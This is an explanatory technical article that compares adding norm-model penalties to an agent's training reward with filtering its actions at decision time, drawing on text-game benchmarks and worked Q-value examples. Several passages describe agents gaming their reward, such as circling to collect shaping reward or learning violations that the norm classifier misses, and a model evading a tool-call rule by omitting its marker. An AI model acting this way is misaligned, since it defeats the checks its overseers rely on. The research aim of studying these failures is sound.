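# Norm penalties in training or norm filters at decision time: two ways to use a learned norm model in an acting agent

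## Norm models, acting agents, and where a verdict can enter

A norm model is a machine-learning classifier that takes a short description of an action, such as "I took the old man's wallet", and returns a score for how likely that action is to break an everyday social or moral norm. In 2021 researchers began attaching such classifiers to agents that play text games, because an agent that learns only to score points will steal or kill whenever doing so earns points. A designer can lower the agent's reward during training each time the norm model flags an action, or can leave the reward unchanged and consult the norm model when the agent chooses an action. The two methods can differ in what the agent learns, in what happens once the classifier is removed, and in how strongly the agent's search for points pushes it to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

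### An agent in a text game

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number from the environment called the task reward, which measures progress on the task without regard to norms. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built a small game called Superhero World, in which the player has to stop a bank robbery. The player must first get information about the robbery from an informant, either by beating the informant or by doing the informant a favor and asking. The game gives the same small reward for the information either way, but the designers made the violent route shorter.

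Shortness matters because of how agents value the future. Many text-game agents learn Q-values: the Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking it in the present situation. After each step the learning rule moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later reward worth less. Take some invented numbers: the information is worth 1 point, γ is 0.9, and nothing later in the game matters. Beating the informant pays at once, so its Q-value settles at 1. Doing the favor pays nothing now and leads to a situation in which asking pays 1, so its Q-value settles at 0.9. The agent prefers violence by a tenth of a point.

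Agents of this kind sample an action from a softmax over Q-values instead of always taking the top action. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to its Q-value. If beating the informant has a Q-value of 1 and the alternative has 0.9, the agent beats the informant about 52% of the time.

In games where the player types free text, a language model first proposes a short list of plausible commands, and the Q-values rank only those. No agent can rank every possible command. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) puts the number at around 10¹⁴ for a single step of the adventure *Zork I*.

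### What a norm model takes in and returns

The first norm model that researchers used with agents was trained on a children's comic. *Goofus & Gallant*, a strip in the American magazine *Highlights*, shows one boy who always misbehaves and another who always behaves, so each panel is already labeled. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) replaced the boys' names with pronouns in 1,387 sentences from the strip and trained the language model BERT on half of them. It classified 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty human participants matched the strip's labels 81.8% of the time. The classifier takes one sentence and returns two raw scores, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative". In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the dataset is small and the labels are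 coarse, since the strip marks behavior as right or wrong without naming the principle at stake.

A larger source is the ETHICS dataset of more than 130,000 examples, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) present in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Its commonsense morality portion holds about 21,000 first-person stories, and the classifier has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they did. Crowdworkers wrote the short stories, and the long ones are posts from a Reddit forum on which at least 100 people had voted and 95% agreed. The researchers deliberately left out dilemmas. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a RoBERTa-large language model trained on these stories reached 90.4% on the ordinary test and 63.4% on a harder one, from which the researchers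 had filtered out easy cues.

Delphi, the biggest of the three, is an 11-billion-parameter language model. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. It can answer in free text, and its answers change with some context: killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On unseen examples it matched the crowd's label 92.8% of the time. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the crowd consisted mostly of educated, white Americans.

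A classifier's accuracy on the kind of text it was trained on does little to predict its accuracy inside a game. When Al Nahian and colleagues ran the *Goofus & Gallant* model on Superhero World, "beat the informant" was nearly a tie, with average scores of 0.29 for non-normative and 0.27 for normative. The model rated "shoot the robbers" as more normative than not. Phrasing also affected the scores. Crowdworkers had written three descriptions of every action, and the model misclassified some descriptions of peaceful actions. The ETHICS model has a similar problem. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) gave it the word "I" followed by the agent's command, with no description of the scene. Given one immoral and one harmless command from their games, the model ranked the immoral one as worse 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

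Scores this unreliable shouldn't be fed into an agent raw. Every harmless action would carry a small deduction that depended on its wording, and those deductions could change how the agent ranks harmless actions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore count an action as immoral if it scores above 0.39 and ignore lower scores. They chose 0.39 so that the model would flag 10% of the harmless commands in a sample from the games. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless actions but allow more missed violations, meaning norm-breaking actions that the norm model fails to flag. Several of the agents below use the graded score instead.

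### Four arrangements

Suppose the norm model flags beating the informant and nothing else. The designer then has four ways to make the verdict count.

A norm penalty in training subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward each time the norm model flags an action; Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5. With that penalty, the reward for beating the informant falls from 1 to 0.5, its Q-value settles at 0.5, and the softmax agent picks it about 40% of the time. Al Nahian and colleagues tried two variants, multiplying the task reward either by the normative score or by the gap between the two scores. In games where most steps give no task reward, the norm model's verdict on those steps has no effect, because zero times any score is zero.

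A filter kept on in training leaves the reward as it is and acts on each choice, from the first step of learning onward. The version in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* replaces the Q-value with an adjusted one before the softmax:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if f(a) > τ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise.

Here f(a) is the norm model's score for the action, τ is the threshold and λ sets the filter's strength. With λ at 10, the value used in the experiments, the chance of beating the informant drops to roughly one in 20,000, which is effectively a ban. The chance was 40% with the norm penalty because the penalty was 0.5. In this one-step example, a penalty of 10 would have produced the same odds as the filter, so comparing the two methods at different strengths partly measures the difference in strength. Al Nahian and colleagues also built a filter, for an agent whose network outputs a preference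 for each action directly. They multiplied each preference by the gap between the normative and non-normative scores, with no threshold.

A deployment-only filter arrives after learning has ended. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents purely for game points and then mixed two sets of action probabilities, one from the agent and one from norm classifiers:

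π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_norm(a).

At α = 0 the agent follows its learned policy, and at α = 1 the classifiers alone determine its actions. Mixing the two restricts an action much less than banning it would. At α = 0.5, beating the informant keeps at least half of its original probability, about 26%, however badly the classifiers score it. The agent's Q-value for the beating stays at 1 throughout.

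The remaining arrangement works on the list of candidate actions. Ammanabrolu and colleagues wanted to use Delphi's judgments in their agent, GALAD, but running an 11-billion-parameter model at every step took too much compute. Instead, they ran Delphi once, in advance, to grade the transcripts used to train the 117-million-parameter language model that proposes candidate actions. This model learns what players typically type, and each training example was weighted by 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the action is bad in its context. A command with a 90% chance of being bad had a tenth of the normal influence. The agent started learning the task only after this training, with an ordinary reward and ordinary Q-values. An action like beating the informant would seldom reach the list, so its Q-value would rarely matter.

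The arrangements also differ in when the norm model has to be running:

| Arrangement | What the verdict changes | Norm model runs while the agent learns the task | Norm model runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty in training | The reward | Yes | No |
| Filter kept on in training | The choice among actions | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment-only filter | The choice among actions | No | Yes |
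| Norm judgments in the action proposer | The list of candidates | No, only before | No |

### The trouble with "policy shaping"

Research papers use "policy shaping" for both the filter kept on in training and the deployment-only filter. The term goes back to work by Griffith and colleagues in 2013, in which a human teacher approved or criticized a learning agent's actions. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) describes a method that multiplies the probability the agent assigns to an action by the probability the teacher's feedback assigns to it, then rescales the results to sum to one and uses them to guide exploration. All of this happened during learning. Later writers used the name for almost any method that adjusts an agent's choices without changing its reward, and the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*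 (2026) accordingly places policy shaping outside reward shaping proper. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) has a separate category, value shaping, for methods that alter Q-values, and by that scheme the "policy shaping" in the Jiminy Cricket experiments is misnamed.

The loose usage makes some comparisons easy to misread. Hendrycks and colleagues compare "reward shaping" with "policy shaping", meaning a norm penalty with a filter kept on during training. Mujtaba and colleagues compare "test-time policy shaping" with a training-time method, but both of these are filters, and they differ in when they act. The training-time agent subtracts a harm term from its Q-values while it learns, using nearly the same formula as the Jiminy Cricket filter, and its reward never changes. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about norm penalties. Mujtaba and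 colleagues also cite the Jiminy Cricket work as an example of reward shaping in their introduction and as policy shaping a page later; it contains both.

### Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI

Jiminy Cricket consists of 25 text adventures by the 1980s game company Infocom, in which the player types commands to explore and solve puzzles. A team of students working for Hendrycks and colleagues spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking where something morally relevant happens. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2, and trespassing or lying a 1. A failed attempt is rated one degree lower, but never below 1. An act with any bad aspect counts as bad, even if circumstances might excuse it. The main score, Immorality, adds up the degrees of all bad acts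 toward others in one playthrough. A companion score divides this by the percentage of the game completed, since an agent that gets further has more chances to do wrong. The games often reward immoral acts, which make up 17.2% of the actions that earn reward in expert walkthroughs. Despite the care taken, the labels are rough. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 of the marked moments in context, the workers agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time and with the full label, including degree, only 24% of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues dropped the degrees in their own experiments.

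MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is larger than Jiminy Cricket and simpler to play. It has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the player picks from a printed list of options, so the agent needs no action proposer. Each choice leads to one fixed next scene, so *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) can take the labels for a choice from the scene that follows it. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the benchmark's thirteen kinds of violation, which include deception, stealing, killing, spying and unfairness. The total counts the scenes that contain a violation, so a lie and a killing each add one, whereas Jiminy Cricket would score them 1 and 3. The benchmark also measures disutility and power separately from violations. Disutility counts the scenes in which the agent's actions leave other characters worse off, and power adds up the agent's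 physical, economic and social influence, which it can gain without breaking any everyday norm. Researchers report all of these measures relative to an agent that picks at random, which scores 100. Neither benchmark specifies which norm should take priority when two conflict, but the newer *MoralityGym* (2026) does so by giving every norm its own rank.

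## The case for putting norm verdicts into the training reward

A filter leaves the game's reward for stealing unchanged, so it has to stop the agent from stealing to get that reward. The argument for a penalty is that the designer should lower the reward enough that an agent seeking points has no reason to steal.

The penalized reward is

r′ = r − λ if f > τ, and r′ = r otherwise,

where f is the norm model's score and τ its threshold, as before, and λ is now the size of the penalty. The learning rule stays the same, with r′ in place of r.

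### How a penalty reaches earlier choices

Suppose an agent in a text game needs a map that is worth 1 point, and γ is again 0.9. The dishonest route takes three actions: slide down a chute into a merchant's cellar, walk to the strongbox, and take the map. Nobody can climb back up the chute. The honest route takes four actions, the last of which is buying the map. The norm model flags only the theft.

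Without a penalty, taking the map is worth 1, walking to the strongbox 0.9 and sliding down the chute 0.81. The first action of the honest route is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, so the agent slides down the chute.

Now let λ be 0.5. The first time the agent steals, the learning rule moves the Q-value of taking the map toward 0.5 and changes nothing else. The next time the agent walks to the strongbox, the rule moves the value of walking there toward 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. On a later visit, the value of sliding down the chute moves toward 0.405, well below the honest route's 0.729. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action now turns away at the top of the chute, two moves before the theft, though the norm model flagged neither of the moves leading to it. An agent that samples from the softmax still slides down about 42% of the time, compared with 52% before, because a penalty of 0.5 is small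 on this scale.

A penalty k actions ahead lowers the value of the present action by γᵏλ if the agent's best plan still includes the violation. If the agent can still switch to a harmless plan, the action's value falls only to the value of that plan.

This foresight is the penalty's main appeal. A filter used only at deployment leaves the chute's value at 0.81 and intervenes only at the strongbox, when the agent is already stuck in the cellar with no permitted way to get the map.

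A penalty also lets the norm model take an action's outcome into account, because reward arrives after the agent has acted. "I open the cage" might free a songbird or a tiger, and a filter has to score the command before the result is known. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a framework in which all of the agent's reward comes from judging agents, one for each moral value, that evaluate only the consequences of each action. The environment itself provides no reward. A designer can add or remove a judge without changing the rest of the system, but the agent has to learn again before the change affects its behavior.

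The third advantage is that the agent needs less compute when it acts. A norm model that only supplies reward can be large and slow, because it doesn't have to run after training. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned model with about 7 billion parameters scores harmfulness to help train a language model with 70 million.

The last and most ambitious claimed advantage is that a neural network that has learned to avoid theft in situations the classifier scored may also avoid it in situations the classifier never scored. The mathematics does not guarantee this. The evidence comes from experiments, some on language models that learned moral rules in very simple games.

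### Why the penalty has to change the best policy

Reward shaping usually means adding reward to speed up learning, with no intention of changing the goal, but it can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a target and did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid such accidents. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential as it moves from s to s′:

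F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With this addition the best policy stays the best policy, whatever the potentials are. The lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, go through the proof. Once an agent has learned to act as well as possible, each Q-value equals the expected value of the learning rule's target:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

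Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same equation for a game whose reward is r + F, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as the new Q-value. The Q-values of all actions available in situation s drop by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions' ranking doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar invariance result in 1975, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterized the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. Potential-based rewards only change where the agent's learning starts. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives these rewards makes the same updates throughout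 learning as an agent without them whose Q-values started at the potentials.

This guarantee is a defect when the shaping is meant to enforce a norm. Suppose a designer tries to discourage theft with a potential of 0 for an agent that has not stolen and −0.5 for one that has. The theft changes the agent's reward by 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0, or −0.45 points. If the next action ends the game, where the potential is 0 again, the agent gets 0.5 points back. Discounted by one step, that is 0.45, which cancels the penalty. In a longer game the agent gets the points back over several steps, but the discounted total is the same, so the thief ends up as well off as without the shaping.

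A norm penalty is supposed to make a different policy the best one, so it can't be potential-based, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Mistaken flags will change the best policy as readily as correct ones. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in 2024 that an agent rewarded for complying with a norm may, like the cyclist riding in circles, drag out its task to collect more of the reward. They recommended penalizing violations instead.

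### A price or a ban

The standard objection is that an agent will still violate a norm when the gain outweighs a fixed penalty. If the map is worth 10 points and the penalty is still 0.5, the chute is worth 0.81 × 9.5, or about 7.7, against 7.29 for the honest route, and the agent goes back to stealing. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot controllers, rejects a fixed weight on safety because high-reward behavior can remain favored even when it exceeds the limit on safety violations.

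*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how steeply the best policy depends on the penalty for violations. The agent has a reputation between 0 and 1. A violation lowers it immediately, and good behavior restores it over a number of steps that the designer controls. The method multiplies positive task rewards by the reputation and enlarges negative ones, up to double, when the reputation is low. Al Nahian and colleagues had also multiplied rewards by a norm score, but in their method a violation on a step with no reward went unpenalized. In HAVA, the damage to the agent's reputation lasts, so a violation also reduces later rewards.

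The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step, and a social norm forbids walking on the lawn. If a lost reputation takes four steps to recover, walking straight across the lawn is worth 86 points and the detour around it is worth 67. If recovery takes five steps, the straight route is worth only 15, but a route that crosses less of the lawn is worth 75, which is still more than the detour. The detour becomes the best route only when recovery takes nine steps. It is worth 67 in every case, so a designer can make the punishment harsher without reducing the reward for good behavior.

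The obvious response is to raise the penalty λ until no violation increases the agent's total reward. If the agent always has a harmless option, this is guaranteed once λ exceeds the difference between the most and the least task reward it could still collect. A designer who knows roughly how large that difference is can set λ high enough for the penalty to work as a ban on every act the norm model flags.

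Experiments in the arcade game Pac-Man support the reply and show how many points agents lose by following a norm. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler write each norm as a logical formula that describes a violation, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the formula comes true. They call this combination a normative restraining bolt. The norms are explicit rules, so the experiments don't test the effect of classifier errors. Eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points. Agents without a norm ate 3.7 ghosts per game and scored 1,490 on average. Agents with a norm against eating ghosts ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games and scored 869. The drop of about 620 points is smaller than the 740 or so points per game that the ghosts had been worth, so the lost ghost points account for all of it. The agents with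 the norm also won more often, in 93% of games instead of 84%.

The penalty that did this was 1,637 points, over eight times the reward for eating a ghost. To find it, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 penalties between 50 and 5,000 and trained five policies with each. The search takes more computing time with more norms, since training a single policy for the hardest combinations took around five hours on one processor core. Norms can also conflict. When a second rule required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, too high a penalty for eating ghosts made the agent break the second rule more often.

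They also argue that an absolute ban is sometimes the wrong aim. If a self-driving car must put avoiding collisions ahead of everything else, its best policy is to stay in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. A finite penalty lets the car drive and still makes it careful. This flexibility also helps when the norm model wrongly flags a harmless action, because the agent can accept the penalty if the action is important enough.

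Both projects weaken the other claims for the penalty, though. Norms that depend on the past require some record of it. The Pac-Man policy takes as input the current state of a small monitor for each norm, and HAVA's policy takes the agent's reputation, so both still need something to check norms after training. HAVA also enforces its most serious rules outside the reward. In a traffic simulation, it replaced any illegal or dangerous speed with the closest permitted one and used the reputation only for the social norms, which a model had learned from simulated drivers. When Varys and colleagues removed the hard rules and relied on the learned norms alone, the agent drove through a junction without giving way.

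Foresight also has limits in practice. When the Pac-Man agents had to learn from images of the screen, training failed for combinations of conflicting norms. The penalty for not eating a ghost came only when the score reached 100, long after the choices that caused it, and the agents didn't learn to connect the two.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

A designer can avoid guessing λ by setting a limit on violations and letting training find the penalty. Researchers call this constrained training, or Lagrangian training after the mathematical method behind it. The agent maximizes its expected task reward J_R subject to the condition that its expected number of flagged actions, J_C, stays at or below a limit d. In practice, it maximizes

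J_R − λ · (J_C − d),

and after each round of learning the algorithm changes the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect: λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once it is safe, which lets the agent go back to pursuing reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping two sets of estimates, one for future reward and one for future cost. With a fixed penalty, a single Q-value mixes the two.

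For the map worth 10 points, stealing and buying break even at a penalty of 1. Suppose the penalty starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.1 thefts per game, η is 0.5, and the agent relearns its best policy after each adjustment. At first the agent steals in every game, so the penalty rises by 0.45 each time and reaches 1.4 after two adjustments. The agent then buys the map. Its thefts are now below the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.05 at a time until it drops below 1 and the agent steals again. The cycle repeats, and over the long run the agent steals in about one game in ten.

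The adjusted penalty solves the problem that SafeDojo raises, because it rises with the stakes. But a limit above zero lets the agent commit some violations. The limit also applies to the total over a whole game and, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* points out, guarantees nothing about any single moment. If the verdict only flags whether an act violates a norm, a killing counts the same toward the limit as a lie.

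Setting the limit to zero creates a different problem, because the penalty can then only rise. A norm model that flags harmless actions the agent can't avoid will push it up indefinitely. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* puts a ceiling on the penalty, which makes it a fixed penalty again whenever it reaches that ceiling. If the norm model flags a tenth of harmless commands, as the one in the Jiminy Cricket experiments does, a strict limit would mostly teach the agent to avoid harmless actions.

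### Moral rewards for language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) give the clearest evidence that a trained norm can carry over to new situations. They trained Gemma 2, a small open language model with 2 billion parameters, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

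The prompt never named the game. It showed the payoffs, called the moves "action1" and "action2", and told the model what each player had done last time. The main opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Training lasted 1,000 episodes and used proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a common algorithm that makes outputs more likely when they earn more than expected. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

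| Reward | What the model earned |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own points |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Game + deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated |

Any output that wasn't a legal move cost 6 points.

The model rewarded with game points learned to defect. The deontological model soon avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time, and it learned to cooperate in general, although its reward did not depend on how it treated defectors. The utilitarian model learned mutual cooperation.

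The combined reward is the closest to a norm penalty on an ordinary task, and it bears on the objection that an agent will break a norm whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. In any single round, defecting gains a player exactly 1 point, whatever the other player does. The penalty was 3, so breaking the norm always lowered the player's reward for that round. The model still defected about half the time to gain points, but it learned not to defect against cooperators.

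Moral training could also partly undo selfish training. Some models trained for 500 episodes with game points as the reward, then for 500 with a purely moral reward. They became more cooperative, though less so during training than models that had received a moral reward from the start. In later tests the two groups played similarly.

The generalization test took place after training, with no moral reward. The models played four other two-player games with different payoffs against an opponent who moved at random, and the moves were renamed "action3" and "action4". The deontological model kept its norm in all four games. It mostly defected against defectors and almost never against cooperators. The utilitarian model did worse by its own standard. It had learned to cooperate in the training game, where cooperation served its goal, and it cooperated nearly every time in the new games, even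 in one where the highest combined score required some defection.

It is less clear how much the models learned about the norm and how much they learned about the labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" at test time, the models' behavior changed because they had tied their habits to the labels. The models also tended to choose the familiar label in unrelated prompts that mentioned a game or another agent's previous action but had no payoffs. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove generalization. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that moral behavior learned from reward can't be reproduced in new environments, and that the agent has no justification for it beyond having maximized the reward.

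Later work partly answers the first complaint. *Pedagogical Games* reports that a language model trained only on numerical games with moral rewards took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction appeared only after training on public goods games, in which a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot, and only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity, the kind Tennant and colleagues used, didn't produce this reduction. So moral training can affect behavior well beyond the situations in which an agent was rewarded, but whether it does seems to depend on the choice of training environment.

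### Learned judges as the source of reward

Tennant and colleagues computed their rewards from exact rules, which is possible in a game with two moves but not for most everyday norms. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists transparency and low cost as strengths of such hand-written rewards, and simplicity and inflexibility as weaknesses. It proposes combining these rewards with learned reward models.

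Researchers who train language models to use software tools have already run into the limits of rules. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a rule penalized the model for calling a tool in response to a malicious request. The rule looked for the marker that normally opens a tool call, but the model could still attempt a call without it. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to recognize real refusals and made its verdict part of the reward. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) goes further by running language-model judges inside the training loop, along with separate rewards for safety. A serious question for this approach is whether training teaches a model to exploit the judges' mistakes.

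*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a rule with a judge. It extends the prisoner's dilemma experiments to models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. One group of models received game points plus a moral reward for their actions, as in the earlier work. Another group received game points plus half the score that a larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the models' moral reasoning. The judge's score depended on the reasoning's consistency and quality, whether it supported the chosen action, and whether the model seemed to be gaming the evaluation.

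Singh then tested the models on 30 written scenarios about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing, scoring each choice from 0 to 1 for how unethical it was. The largest model averaged 0.048 before training, 0.035 after training with the rule and 0.032 with the judge. It also became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it an immoral persona. The 9-billion-parameter model got slightly worse, rising from 0.050 to 0.072 with the rule and 0.067 with the judge. With only 30 scenarios, differences this small don't show that either reward improved ordinary behavior, or that training with a judge works better than training with a rule.

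The training had one large side effect. Rewarding moral conduct in one narrow game made the largest model worse at telling right from wrong elsewhere. Its accuracy on 200 questions from the ETHICS dataset fell from 78% to 66.5% under both moral rewards, while training on game points alone left it at 77.5%. The model's answers remained readable, so the drop came from changes in its moral judgments.

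For a model with 2 billion parameters, the judge's scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around an average of 0.56. PPO learns from differences between rewards, so nearly identical scores give the model almost nothing to learn from.

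## The case for consulting the norm model only when the agent acts

Neufeld and colleagues trained 500 policies to find one penalty that worked in Pac-Man. A designer who uses a deployment-only filter trains the agent once, for task reward alone, and can then try any number of filter strengths. Because the norm model's output is never part of the reward, a change to the norm takes effect at the agent's next action.

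Mujtaba and colleagues are the main advocates of consulting the norm model only when the agent acts. They argue that ethical priorities differ between cultures and tasks, and that a designer who builds one set of norms into training has to retrain the agent whenever the priorities change.

### Changing the norm without retraining the agent

Their experiment covered ten MACHIAVELLI games and 15 measures of behavior: ten kinds of violation, four kinds of power, and disutility. They trained one agent per game, which took several hours each, and one classifier per measure. Any classifier could then steer any agent, at any strength. A training-time method would have needed 150 runs, one for each pairing of game and measure, and another 150 for each additional strength. The researchers trained the classifiers on other games in the benchmark, so a designer could apply them to an eleventh game without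 collecting new labels.

Sagar's *Patronus* shows how much extra training can be needed when the norm model is also consulted during training. It gives agents four moral profiles, each a set of five weights for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Three of the profiles use weights drawn from surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The profiles produced different behavior in the Jiminy Cricket games, but because Sagar kept the filter on in training, each profile required new agents for five games at five starting points, or 25 training runs. With a deployment-only filter, a user could switch profiles by changing the five weights, without retraining.

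A filter also lets the designer log the option that the policy preferred, the classifier's score for it and the option that the agent took. If the agent keeps avoiding something harmless, the designer can use the log to find the classifier responsible. A penalty changes a very large number of network weights, and nobody can later identify which of those changes stopped the agent from stealing. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that shows each playthrough as a chain of scenes, with the violations in red and the options that were open at each point.

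Third, training with a norm penalty rewards an agent for finding violations that the norm model misses, because those violations escape the penalty. An agent trained only for points gets no such reward, since the norm model plays no part in its training. It may still commit violations that the norm model misses, but only because they earn points in the game. Leaving the policy alone also avoids side effects of moral rewards, such as the drop in accuracy on ETHICS questions that Singh found.

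### The classifiers and the mixing rule

Each classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model that takes little compute to run. It takes the text of a scene and one of the options, and returns a raw score for whether that option involves, say, killing. Mujtaba and colleagues trained the classifiers on choices from the benchmark's training games, discarded examples on which the crowdworkers disagreed, and used equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

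The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy on the test games and found an average of 89.6% of the true cases. They also raised many false alarms, because most violations are rare. For example, the data included nearly 100 choices that involved killing and almost 20,000 that didn't. The killing classifier found 94% of the killings, but judging by its published scores, only about one in nine of the options it flagged involved killing. The fairness classifier was the weakest, with 67% accuracy.

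The method converts raw scores into probabilities by reversing their sign and applying a softmax across the options in the scene, so the least suspect option gets the highest probability. If there are several classifiers, it averages their probabilities. The result, P_norm, has weight α in the mixing rule, and the agent's own probabilities have weight 1 − α.

In one of the games, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the agent would kill him 90% of the time, and the classifier scores killing him −2 and sparing him +2. Then P_norm is 2% for killing him and 98% for sparing him. The mixed agent kills him 46% of the time at α = 0.5, 19% at α = 0.8 and 2% at α = 1.

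P_norm depends only on the difference between the scores. It would have been the same if the classifier had returned +6 and +2, and so flagged both options as killings. The false alarms therefore do less damage than the one-in-nine figure suggests.

The same property also causes a problem in scenes where nobody is in danger. Scores of −4 and −6 both mean that killing is very unlikely, yet the softmax converts them into probabilities of 12% and 88%. The classifier then gives much more weight to one harmless option than to another, perhaps only because of how they are worded. The Jiminy Cricket filter avoids this by ignoring every score below its threshold, but the mixing rule has no threshold.

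Mixing is equivalent to drawing each action from the policy with probability 1 − α and from the classifiers otherwise. At α = 0.2 the policy makes most of the choices, but the chance that it makes ten in a row is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An agent that has learned a long route to some points will therefore seldom follow it without interruption.

### Violations and points in MACHIAVELLI

In the results that Mujtaba and colleagues report, points are a percentage of those available in the game, and violations are relative to a random player's 100:

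| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 29.67 | 162.1 | 162.2 | 141.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 104.0 | 92.5 |
| Filter, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 101.0 | 78.9 |
| Filter, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 50.4 | 64.6 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.7 | 102.3 | 98.4 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each filtered agent is steered away from one kind of violation. The killing and deception columns show results for the agents steered away from killing and deception, respectively. The first two columns average over agents steered on different measures. The artificial conscience is Pan and colleagues' competing method, which is applied during training.

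At α = 0.5, the filter brings the reward-only agent's violations down to the level of random play, but the agent loses 47% of its points. The agent with the conscience commits slightly more violations than the filtered agent, 105.7 against 100.1, but keeps nearly all of its points. At α = 0.2, the two methods are level on violations, but the filtered agent scores 19.2 points and the conscience agent 27.65.

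The filter does better on the kind of violation it targets. At α = 0.5 it reduces deception to 78.9, well below the conscience agent's 98.4. At α = 1 it halves killing relative to random play, but the classifiers alone determine every action and the agent earns no more points than a random player.

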